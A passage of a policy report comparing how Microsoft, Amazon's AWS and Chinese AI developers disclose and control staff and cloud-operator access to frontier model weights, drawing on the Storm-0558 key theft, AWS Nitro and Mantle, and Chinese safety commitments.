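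ExploitGym tests whether a model can write working attack code, which is a different skill from finding flaws. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three of its categories. Microsoft rates a model high if it would meaningfully help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. A rating below high is therefore plausible, but Microsoft does not state one. It restricts the model to selected customers it has reviewed, and does not say which employees can use the model or read its weights. An unnamed outside assessor found no critical-severity problems in the model, but this is evidence about the model's behaviour, not about how well its files are protected.

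The framework may not apply to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The model uses about 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters for each token. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, its training would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 333 trillion tokens, far more text than developers normally use. Microsoft made the model by fine-tuning an earlier one, and the 2026 framework also covers fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Microsoft hasn't published how much computing it used for the fine-tuning or for the original model.

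So there is no confirmed case of Microsoft applying its best rule on insiders. It may never have built a model dangerous enough to trigger the rule. The framework governs models that Microsoft develops itself, but the most capable models available to it may still be OpenAI's, to which it has contractual rights. Microsoft (2023) described its frontier work as building on OpenAI's practices.

### The stolen signing key

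The best outside evidence about Microsoft's security predates the framework and does not concern AI models. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The board was made up of US officials and private-sector experts and investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully with its review.

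The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken travelled to Beijing.

Storm-0558 didn't need anyone's password because it had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a person logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a short digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Other servers accept the token because the signature is valid. With Microsoft's key, Storm-0558 could make its own tokens.

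Microsoft created that key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, so it should have been useless by then. But the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams that old keys were still active. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email system did not properly distinguish between consumer and business keys, so a pass signed with the consumer key also opened government mailboxes. With both the key and the flaw, the hackers could have entered essentially any Exchange Online account.

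The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in through "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert its security staff had written to look for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so when it learned of the breach, it could not see what the hackers had already done.

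### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft never established how or when the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from a quantum computer that could break its encryption to an insider who stole the key while Microsoft was creating it. Nine months after discovering the theft, it had confirmed none of them.

In September 2023 Microsoft nevertheless published a post explaining how the hackers could have obtained the key. It said that a computer had crashed in April 2021 and that the automatic record of the crash, which contained the key, was then moved to a less protected network that the hackers could access through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash record containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft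 had argued that the errors were "not material", but the board disagreed. Customers who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that exposed the key.

Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of Affirmed's engineers a corporate login. Storm-0558 had probably already compromised the engineer's device, and it used the login to enter Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes this earlier intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence of a link.

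Storm-0558 was an outside attacker. Microsoft's insider-threat investigation found no sign that a dishonest employee had helped, and the company told the board that this remained unlikely. The finding is only partly reassuring, because Microsoft lacked the logs that would have recorded how the key left. But the board's account gives no evidence that an employee helped, and the breach should not count as insider misuse.

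The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Its reasons included that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys, missed the compromise of the engineer's laptop, delayed correcting the post, and lacked controls that other large cloud companies already had. The board also cited a second intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which a group that the US government has linked to Russian intelligence accessed senior corporate email, internal systems and some of Microsoft's source code.

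### Which findings apply to model weights

The board's advice on protecting signing keys also applies in principle to model weights, because both are secret files that a thief can keep using once copied. The board wants companies to store keys in isolated systems and release them as rarely as possible. Similarly, RAND wants developers to let researchers use the weights without receiving the files. An old checkpoint that nobody remembers to delete or protect is comparable to the forgotten 2016 key.

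Signing keys and model weights need different protections because they differ in size. A signing key is small enough to stay permanently inside a dedicated security device that signs tokens on request. Weights can take up terabytes and have to sit in the memory of many processors while the model runs. An alarm for large transfers would have missed the theft of the key but might well catch a theft of weights.

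The hackers' copy of the key stopped working once Microsoft cancelled the key. Replacing keys regularly was one of the board's main recommendations, but it does not help protect model weights, because a developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model.

Of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations, the one on logging applies most directly to model weights. The Board recommends that cloud companies record all access to the systems that handle their cryptographic keys, continuously examine the records for "unauthorized insider or external threat actor activity", and keep them for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Microsoft cancelled the 2016 key in June 2023, so under this recommendation it would have had to keep the earliest records for about nine years, until at least June 2025. A developer that kept its weight-access logs for only 30 days would have none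 from the time of a theft if the stolen weights appeared a year later. Microsoft's framework does not give a log retention period for any of its models.

The flaw in how email servers checked tokens was specific to Microsoft's login systems and is only indirectly relevant to model weights. If a model's storage relies on the same kind of token, role-based access control would treat a hacker with a forged token as an authorised researcher and let them in. The stolen key could also have given access to some other Microsoft applications, but the board did not report that anyone used it to reach an AI model.

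The uncorrected post may be the finding most relevant to readers of access disclosures. Microsoft made a specific public statement about its own security, learned that it was wrong, and left it up for about four months after admitting the error to investigators. Those investigators could ask questions that ordinary readers could not, and nobody with comparable powers is known to have examined what Microsoft says about access to its model weights.

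### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, about four months after it disclosed the breach. The initiative is meant to change how the whole company designs, builds and runs its products, and it covers logins, networks, software development and attack detection. The board said that Microsoft's chief executive and directors should oversee it directly and closely. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, though this figure doesn't measure how much security improved.

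Microsoft reported the latest figures itself in *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of the July 2026 progress report.

| Microsoft's figure, July 2026 | What it could mean for insiders |
|---|---|
| Login methods that resist phishing protect 99.97% of user-device pairs | Makes it harder for outsiders to pose as staff; doesn't restrain staff |
| Public access revoked for more than 732,000 resources | Mainly a defence against outsiders |
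| 1.4 million unused applications removed | Fewer forgotten routes into systems for anyone |
| 98.7% isolation of credentials across internal boundaries | May limit how far one misused login reaches |
| 83% of software pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | Makes it harder to slip tampered code into products |
| More than 350 detection rules, increasingly based on behaviour | Could catch an employee who acts unusually |

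None of these figures measures access to weights, and even the highest percentage can leave an important gap. If Microsoft had a million user-device pairs, the remaining 0.03 percent would be 300 pairs, and one of them could belong to an administrator of the system that stores a model.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) counted 28 objectives. If the total hasn't changed, the other ten have presumably moved more slowly.

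Microsoft says it has made progress on one cause of the 2023 breach, the way its products check login tokens. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reported from the first progress report that standard software checked more than 73 percent of the tokens Microsoft's business login system issued for the company's own applications. Microsoft says the share has since passed 94 percent. Uniform checks should make it less likely that one product accepts a token another would refuse.

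Microsoft's claims most relevant to insider access include no numbers. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft products, quotes the company as saying it has "significantly reduced" the number of people with administrator roles in its engineering system and reduced access to its code-signing services. Least privilege requires such cuts, but "significantly reduced" could mean a fall from 5,000 administrators to 2,500 or from 200 to 20, so outsiders can't tell how many people still have the power to alter software.

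It is unconfirmed whether anyone outside Microsoft has checked the initiative's figures. TechTarget and Practical 365 reported some of them but did not test them. Microsoft's products hold security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but the outside audits involved cover particular products and controls. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended a more useful check, in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would review each year which protections the major cloud companies had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer. It is also unconfirmed whether CISA has ever done this.

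### China-based engineers and their escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Their access was authorised but indirect. They couldn't hold the necessary security clearances, so workers in the United States, known as digital escorts, entered commands for them. ProPublica found that many of the escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command.

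Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements and that the engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also said it had told the government about the escort model. Within days of the report, it announced that engineering teams based in China would no longer provide technical help with the Defense Department's cloud services. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department mentioned escorted access but not engineers in China.

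ProPublica's reporting is evidence of a weak control, not a breach, because it didn't show that any engineer had misused the arrangement. The control resembled a two-person rule on paper, but an escort who can't understand the commands doesn't meet NIST's standard for such a rule, even if both people are honest.

The same weakness could affect access to weights. Microsoft's rule for high-risk models limits access to certain teams, but it doesn't cover cases where someone outside those teams asks a member to run a command. Microsoft also doesn't say where team members work or whether they include contractors.

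## Amazon's framework and what cloud operators can reach

Amazon devotes more of its safety framework to security than Meta, xAI or Microsoft does, but most of that text describes its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS rents out computers and also runs other developers' models. Insider access at Amazon therefore involves both the staff who can reach the company's own Nova models and the cloud staff who might be able to reach a competitor's.

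### What is specific to model weights

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris summit in February 2025. It sets thresholds for three dangerous abilities: guiding a non-expert to build a weapon of mass destruction, helping a moderately skilled hacker find and exploit valuable software flaws, and fully automating the development of dangerous models. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon promises measures against unauthorised access to the model's weights or its guardrails, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. Covering guardrails is useful because an employee who could switch off the filters could misuse the model without touching the weights.

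Only a few sentences in the framework concern the model files. Amazon encrypts model data and checkpoints in its computing clusters. Before engineers and data scientists can reach any model systems or data, they must belong to the correct "Critical Permission Groups" and log in with a hardware token from a company-managed computer. Amazon also encrypts the temporary local copies that staff make for experiments. This covers the research copies that other companies leave out, but "local" is ambiguous. If it includes laptops, the practice falls short of RAND's SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

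The rest is general cloud security, set out in a three-page appendix, though several of the controls would work against a dishonest employee. Amazon runs background checks on staff where local law allows, and watches for unusual patterns in how they open code, wiki pages and design documents. Those examples suggest the monitoring may protect training methods better than it protects weights. Every code change must involve two people. Data-centre staff have no access to the software running on the machines, and engineers have no privileged access to services they don't build or operate.

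Amazon also updates permissions automatically when people change jobs or go on and off call, which should prevent the leftover access that may explain xAI's second leaked key. This gives less protection against an insider who is willing to wait for an on-call shift. If 12 engineers take turns being on call, two each week, only two have access at any moment, but all 12 will have had it after six weeks.

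The framework is weakest for models that Amazon has not released. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it until safeguards are in place, but it does not promise to stop using the model internally before then. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse by customers but leaves Amazon's staff as its only users. Amazon says it is still designing more advanced security for models at that level, but does not describe it.

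Amazon also answered questions about security in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The questionnaire asks how a developer limits access to unreleased weights, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Amazon answered these and two other security questions in two sentences, praising its existing controls and referring readers to the framework. The framework answers the question about insider threats but gives no schedule for reviewing security measures as a whole.

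| Question | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|
| Which assets? | Model data, checkpoints, temporary copies and guardrails; monitoring of code and design documents |
| Which roles, or how many people? | Engineers and data scientists in the correct permission groups; "the smallest number of personnel" for production systems, without a figure |
| Who approves access? | Rules based on job and on-call status, with regular audits; no named approver for weights |
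| Does copying need a second person? | Two-person rules for code changes and "more sensitive operations"; no mention of copying weights |
| What is logged, and who reads it? | Automated monitoring of staff access to sensitive resources; a security team investigates alerts |
| Does it cover internal use? | Tests during training, but no rule on which staff may use an unreleased model |
| Does the wording bind? | Firm present-tense statements about current practice; only "appropriate" safeguards at the thresholds |
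| Has anyone outside checked? | A design review of AWS's servers; no published check of staff access to Nova's weights |

These answers are better than xAI's and in places better than Microsoft's, mainly because Amazon explains how permissions work as well as naming them. But Amazon gives no headcount. It promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon has published a revision, or whether any Nova model used enough computing for SB 53 to require one that covers internal use.

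### The Nova evaluations

Amazon's published evaluations of two Nova models don't cover staff access or weight security. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that Nova Premier was below all three thresholds. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) concluded the same about Nova 2.0 Lite in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Amazon's promise of extra security for a critical model therefore did not apply to either model.

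The 2026 evaluation contains one clue about internal use. METR, which reviewed the results on automated research, writes that Amazon gave it information to put an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public release. The evaluation doesn't include that limit, so readers can't tell from it how long Amazon's staff might have had the model before the public did.

In the same evaluation, a study with nearly 800 participants, Nova 2.0 Lite improved the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. These safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so an employee who could run the model without them would get unfiltered answers. METR had recommended in 2025 that Amazon repeat some Nova Premier tests with safeguards disabled. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon did so, or who can use a version without safeguards.

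Amazon's staff use Nova for sensitive work. Eric Brandwine, an Amazon engineer and vice president, said the company had adapted versions of Nova to particular security tasks, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Inforce 2025*. He didn't say which employees could use them.

### Following a partner's weights through AWS

Bedrock is the AWS service that lets customers use models from many developers, including Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Data protection* explains that each developer has one "Model Deployment Account" in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into the accounts, which the developer can't log in to. AWS doesn't mention weights in this passage, but a model can't answer requests without them.

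This arrangement keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but the developer also can't see directly who accesses the account holding its model. If Anthropic limited weight access to 50 of its own employees, the limit would not apply to anyone on the Bedrock team.

The weights then pass through three states, and each exposes them to different people.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, says the files for its models on Bedrock are encrypted in storage. Encryption protects the files from someone who steals a disk or gains access to them without the key. It doesn't keep out the Bedrock service, which has to decrypt the files to run the model. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, customers who have adapted a model may supply their own key, but Bedrock then needs a grant that allows it to decrypt with that key. AWS says that no human can log in to the machines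 that run its key service, so the most important insiders at this stage are those who can change which accounts may use a key.

When a server loads the model, it decrypts the files and holds the weights in its ordinary memory. Anyone who could log in to that server with enough privileges, or copy its memory, could take the weights in readable form.

The server then moves the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's calculations. The weights stay there for as long as the server is answering requests, which could be weeks. Encrypting the stored files doesn't protect the weights in memory, so the controls on the running machine matter more during that time.

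### Nitro and the question of who the customer is

An ordinary cloud server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine among several customers. Administrators who can log in to the hypervisor may be able to read every customer's memory. AWS designed its Nitro System to prevent this. AWS moved jobs such as networking and storage onto cards that are physically separate from the main board but usually share its enclosure and power supply, according to its *The components of the Nitro System*. A security chip protects against unauthorised changes to the machine's basic software. The small hypervisor that remains has no login.

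AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff who maintain the servers can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. This is a stronger control than least privilege because Nitro is designed so that the powerful permission doesn't exist, whereas under least privilege somebody still holds it and could misuse it.

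But Nitro protects AWS's customers from AWS, and on Bedrock the customer renting the machine is the Bedrock team, which is part of AWS. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says customers need to take separate steps to keep their own staff out of a machine. Nitro alone would therefore not stop a Bedrock engineer from logging in to a server that runs a partner's model, if the team had allowed logins. For the same reason, Nitro doesn't keep Amazon's Nova researchers away from Nova's weights.

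### What Mantle adds

In December 2025, AWS introduced Mantle, a newer engine for running models on Bedrock. Mantle is meant to extend the Nitro approach to the Bedrock team by removing any technical means for AWS operators to reach customer data. Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, writes in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that AWS does not install remote-login tools or serial consoles anywhere in Mantle, and that it must sign and verify every software update before the update can run.

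The services that handle weights are also protected by attestation. A security component measures the software on a machine and signs the result, so that another system can check the machine is running exactly the approved code. Attestation protects a secret best when the secret's owner does the checking. If Anthropic held the decryption key for Claude and released it only to machines that passed its own check, AWS could not secretly run different software with the weights. Liguori doesn't say whether developers can do this. If only AWS checks the measurements, the developer still has to trust AWS.

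Herzog, AWS's security chief, went further than Liguori on weights, saying in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle gives them industry-leading protection. Liguori's firmest promise covers "customer data", and his examples are prompts and answers. Because the servers have no login tools, weights on them should be as well protected as customer data, but neither Liguori nor Herzog explains who can reach the stored copies of the weights.

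| Who wants the weights | Does Nitro stop them? | Does Mantle stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| A technician who maintains the servers | Yes, by design, unless they can attack the hardware | The same |
| A Bedrock engineer who wants to log in | Not by itself | Yes, by design, on the servers running the model |
| An engineer who writes Bedrock's software | No | Only if someone catches the harmful change before release |
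| AWS's senior management | No | Probably not, because AWS approves the software |

The third row describes the most realistic route for a skilled insider. The main defence against it would be Amazon's two-person rule on code changes, which depends on how well the second reviewer can recognise a copying routine hidden in an otherwise legitimate update.

It's also unclear how much of Bedrock runs on Mantle. AWS uses the name for both the engine and a web address where customers send requests, as AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* explains. Customers can reach Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, through the Mantle address or an older one. It is unconfirmed whether requests to the older address also run on the Mantle engine.

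### When staff may read the prompts

Mantle's promise about prompts already has an exception. In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* now says that for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic doesn't receive them.

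Six months before the June launch, Liguori wrote that no operator from AWS, the customer or the developer could access customer data anywhere in Mantle. Amazon likewise said in its OECD filing that Bedrock did not store or review prompts. Both statements may have been accurate at the time, but they no longer hold for these two models, although customers must opt in to the review before using either one.

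The exception doesn't expose Anthropic's weights, but it shows that AWS can choose to have the service copy data out of a machine even if nobody can log in to it. A competitor could use the retained material for distillation. Amazon's defence against that is a promise that it does not use Bedrock prompts or answers to train Nova, for which it cites its service terms.

AWS staff have also used Anthropic's restricted models. AWS reports that it used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations, to find security flaws in its own critical code. AWS's testers later helped Anthropic strengthen Fable 5's safeguards. This authorised use doesn't show whether AWS staff had access to the models' weights, but a count of only Anthropic's employees would leave these people out.

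### Confidential computing and accelerators

Confidential computing, which the EU Code lists among its measures, uses hardware to protect data in use. In its most common form, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's staff can't read, and the chip's manufacturer, usually AMD or Intel, vouches for the attestation. A dishonest host would need a flaw in the chip or the manufacturer's help to get around this protection. With Nitro, AWS designs the protective hardware, operates the machines and supplies the evidence about them, so a customer has to trust one company for all three.

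AWS uses the term "confidential computing" more broadly. Its definition centres on protecting customers from the cloud operator and the operator's software, and a machine that nobody can log in to meets much of that definition. The term in Amazon's framework therefore does not necessarily mean that every chip encrypts its memory.

The difference matters most for accelerators, where the weights are held for most of the time they are in use. Protection built for a server's main processor doesn't automatically extend to the accelerators attached to it. AWSInsider (2024) reported that in April 2024 AWS was still only planning to extend Nitro's encryption to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and its own Trainium 2. In slides for a confidential computing conference, AWS (2026) claimed to enforce confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". The slides do not establish which chips encrypt their memory,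 or which chips run each partner's model.

Large models make this harder because their weights are split across several chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A terabyte of weights would need at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A complete design has to protect every chip and every link between them. The chips must also have the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so the protection ultimately depends on nobody being able to probe the hardware. The host's own technicians are best placed to try. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes video surveillance, biometric checks and intrusion detection at its data centres, and Amazon says it keeps records of physical access for at least ten years.

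Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell confidential virtual machines based on AMD and Intel processors, including versions with Nvidia accelerators. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see their data, and Google's Access Approval is similar. These are products for cloud customers, and their current details are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether either company uses confidential virtual machines to run another developer's frontier model, or has an equivalent of Mantle that excludes the staff of its own model-hosting service.

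### What the outside review covered

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in late 2022 to examine the design of Nitro. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims AWS had made about Nitro's programming interfaces. AWS quotes NCC Group's conclusion that it found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise those claims. The reviewers agreed that AWS employees have no way to log in to the host, and that no administrative command can reach customer content on it.

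NCC Group's review is outside evidence, and none of the other companies discussed so far has published anything comparable about access by its own operators. But it covers much less than Amazon's framework might suggest. The framework, which is about frontier models, cites the review in support of "Zero Operator Access". NCC Group assessed a general-purpose cloud server and published its findings more than two years before AWS introduced Mantle, so the review can't show that Bedrock's engineers are unable to reach a partner's weights.

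The phrase "as a matter of design" also matters because a reviewer can confirm that the plans contain no login without confirming that every machine in service matches them. It is unconfirmed whether NCC Group tested live servers, or whether anyone outside AWS has reviewed Mantle or Nitro's protection for accelerators. A useful test would give an outside team a Bedrock engineer's credentials and ask it to extract a dummy set of weights.

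### Technical bars, contracts and rivals

In its 2026 slides, AWS lists hardware, software and contracts among the layers that enforce its limits on operator access. Hardware and software can stop an employee regardless of intent. A contract can't physically stop anyone, but it gives the injured party a claim for damages and the company a strong reason to supervise its staff.

Contracts matter more when the threat is the host company itself. AWS builds Nitro and Mantle and can change both. If its management decided to copy a partner's model, engineers could presumably write, approve and sign an update that did so. This seems unlikely, because the engineers might refuse or tell someone, and discovery would do enormous commercial damage. But in that case the developer would be relying on AWS's contract and its interest in keeping customers rather than on any technical barrier.

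AWS says its service terms, which apply to cloud customers, include the restrictions on operator access. A developer that delivers its weights to AWS presumably has a separate agreement, but it is unconfirmed whether any such agreement limits how many AWS staff can reach the weights or lets the developer inspect the access logs. It is also unconfirmed what Anthropic or OpenAI has said publicly about trusting its hosts with weights. Anthropic applies one set of policies to its most capable models on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the best-known policy, which requires at least 30 days' retention, covers customers' prompts rather than model weights.

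A model's availability on a cloud platform doesn't by itself show who runs it. AWS customers can use Claude through Bedrock or through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, but that doesn't establish whether the weights are on machines that Microsoft's staff administer.

Frontier developers now run models in the data centres of direct rivals. Bedrock is the clearest case, because AWS describes copying partners' models into accounts that its own team controls, while another part of Amazon develops Nova. OpenAI's models appear to be hosted on Bedrock as Anthropic's are, since the Hacker News thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic* quotes AWS documentation on how Bedrock retains suspicious traffic to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic also leases computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's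 owner, but it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic keeps weights on those machines.

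## What Chinese developers have published

Unlike the four American companies, no Chinese developer had published a safety framework as of METR's December 2025 count. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a voluntary pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

The alliance is a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. CAICT, a ministry think tank, drafted the text. Seventeen companies signed in December 2024, including six of the seven Chinese developers compared here. MiniMax signed under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu, and an English copy of the list calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest". Moonshot AI is not on the list and did not sign the Seoul commitments either.

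ByteDance signed the promise through Volcano Engine, its cloud business. Volcano Engine sells access to ByteDance's Seed models, but a different team develops them. It isn't clear whether the promise covers the researchers who can access unreleased weights.

### Six commitments without the word "weights"

The six commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. None of them mentions model weights, insiders or staff permissions.

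Access controls appear only in the third commitment. Signatories promise to encrypt "operational data" and control access to it, to protect business secrets, users' privacy and databases that users upload. Under the same clause, models must not reveal the protected information without authorisation, so the clause seems to be about a chatbot leaking a customer's documents. Applying it to an engineer copying a weight file would be a strained reading, though a company could argue that its weights are a business secret.

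Two other promises could help against insiders. Signatories will look for data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), which an employee can do as easily as an outsider. They will also monitor their infrastructure, run regular penetration tests (staged break-ins) and plan how to respond to incidents. However, the infrastructure promise covers hardware and software "used in AI system deployments", so it may not apply to a research cluster that holds an unreleased model.

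Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found strong similarities, including some identical language, between the Chinese firms' commitments and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That description is fair for the promises on testing and transparency, but the two texts differ greatly on insider access.

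| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights | Not mentioned |
| Employees | Covered as possible insider threats | A safety leader and specialist teams; no limits on what staff can reach |
| Data | No separate commitment | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it |
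| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity in general; encourage outsiders to report flaws | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response |
| Testing | Internal and external tests for severe threats | Tests by specialists before a release or update; outside testers not mentioned |
| Dangerous models | Set thresholds; stop if safeguards can't keep risks below them | Set "realistic" risk baselines; no promise to stop |
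| Open-source models | No separate commitment | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Disclose governance measures; no set document or deadline |

The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure, as Singer also notes, and it covers open-source releases, which matter more to Chinese developers. Singer suggests China left out firm red lines because its government wanted to signal support for the AI industry after a crackdown on technology companies. That could explain why the text has no promise to stop, but not why it leaves out weights, because a rule against theft by employees would protect a company's investment without slowing its research much.

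Of the seven developers, only Zhipu and MiniMax have made the stronger Seoul promise. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax did so on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. METR's count two months later is consistent with that. Whether Zhipu or MiniMax published a framework in 2026 is unconfirmed.

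### The 2025 update and its disclosures

CnAISDA released a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions that acts as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and extended the sixth to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The data security clause did not change, so the revised text still did not mention weights.

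Five more companies had signed by then, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on AI safety governance, gives the same total of 22. Whether Moonshot or any other developer has signed since is unconfirmed.

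The first published evidence of compliance appeared the same month. CAICT counts 18 companies that disclosed 43 practices between them, covering how they organise safety teams, set risk baselines, test models and respond to emergencies. The types of practice it lists do not include staff access to weights. Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies. For example, they show that signatories have incident-response plans, but not whether ByteDance's plan covers an employee who tampers with a model.

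Nobody is known to have checked the disclosures. CAICT writes that the industry could in future use outside testing to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice, which implies that such testing was not yet routine. CAICT is also not neutral, since it drafted the commitments, promotes them abroad, and thanks Tencent and Alibaba for helping with its report.

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's participation. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. An anonymous reader replied under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had joined the July disclosures. Concordia AI describes five companies joining the original 17 and mentions no departures, which fits the reader's version slightly better. But CAICT does not name the 18 companies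 in its report, so DeepSeek's participation is unconfirmed.

The commitments might still lead to binding rules. According to Singer, the alliance's earlier self-discipline pledge, from 2019 and 2020, was a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. However, if regulators copied the current wording, the rules would require companies to control access to operational data but still wouldn't clearly cover model weights.

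### What is known about each company

Companies also publish model papers, security pages and financial filings, any of which could describe internal controls. The table shows which of the seven must publish filings for investors.

| Developer | Signed the AI Safety Commitments? | Filings that could describe internal controls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | None required; private company |
| Alibaba | Yes | US and Hong Kong annual reports |
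| Zhipu | Yes | Hong Kong prospectus and annual reports |
| Moonshot AI | Not listed | None required; private company |
| MiniMax | Yes | Hong Kong prospectus and annual reports |
| ByteDance | Yes, through Volcano Engine | None required; private company |
| Tencent | Yes | Hong Kong annual reports |

US rules require Alibaba to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work. In Hong Kong, boards must review their companies' internal controls at least once a year. Neither duty specifically covers model weights, so a company could meet both with a general account of its information security. It is unconfirmed what any of the four listed companies has told investors about access to its weights.

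The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax are probably the best places to look for disclosures about insider access. Both companies listed in January 2026 and had to tell investors about the main risks to their business. Since their models are their main assets, a leak of an unreleased model or a training method by an employee would be an obvious risk. But a prospectus is more likely to warn that such a leak could happen than to state how many people have the access to cause one.

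CAICT briefly describes Alibaba and Tencent, which have both set up internal organisations for AI safety. Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. CAICT does not explain "model security", which could include the protection of weights. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that checks about 30 kinds of AI software for known flaws. The tool helps against hackers, but an employee with a valid login could get access without exploiting a flaw.

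DeepSeek has published unusually detailed papers on how it trains its models. The version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 also included safety tests, but these measure how the model responds to dangerous requests and don't cover who can access its files. CAICT's report mentions DeepSeek mainly in connection with copies of its models run by other people. CAICT warns that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, opened a network port without a login check by default when people used it to run DeepSeek's models. This put those users at risk, but the warning doesn't cover access by DeepSeek's own staff.

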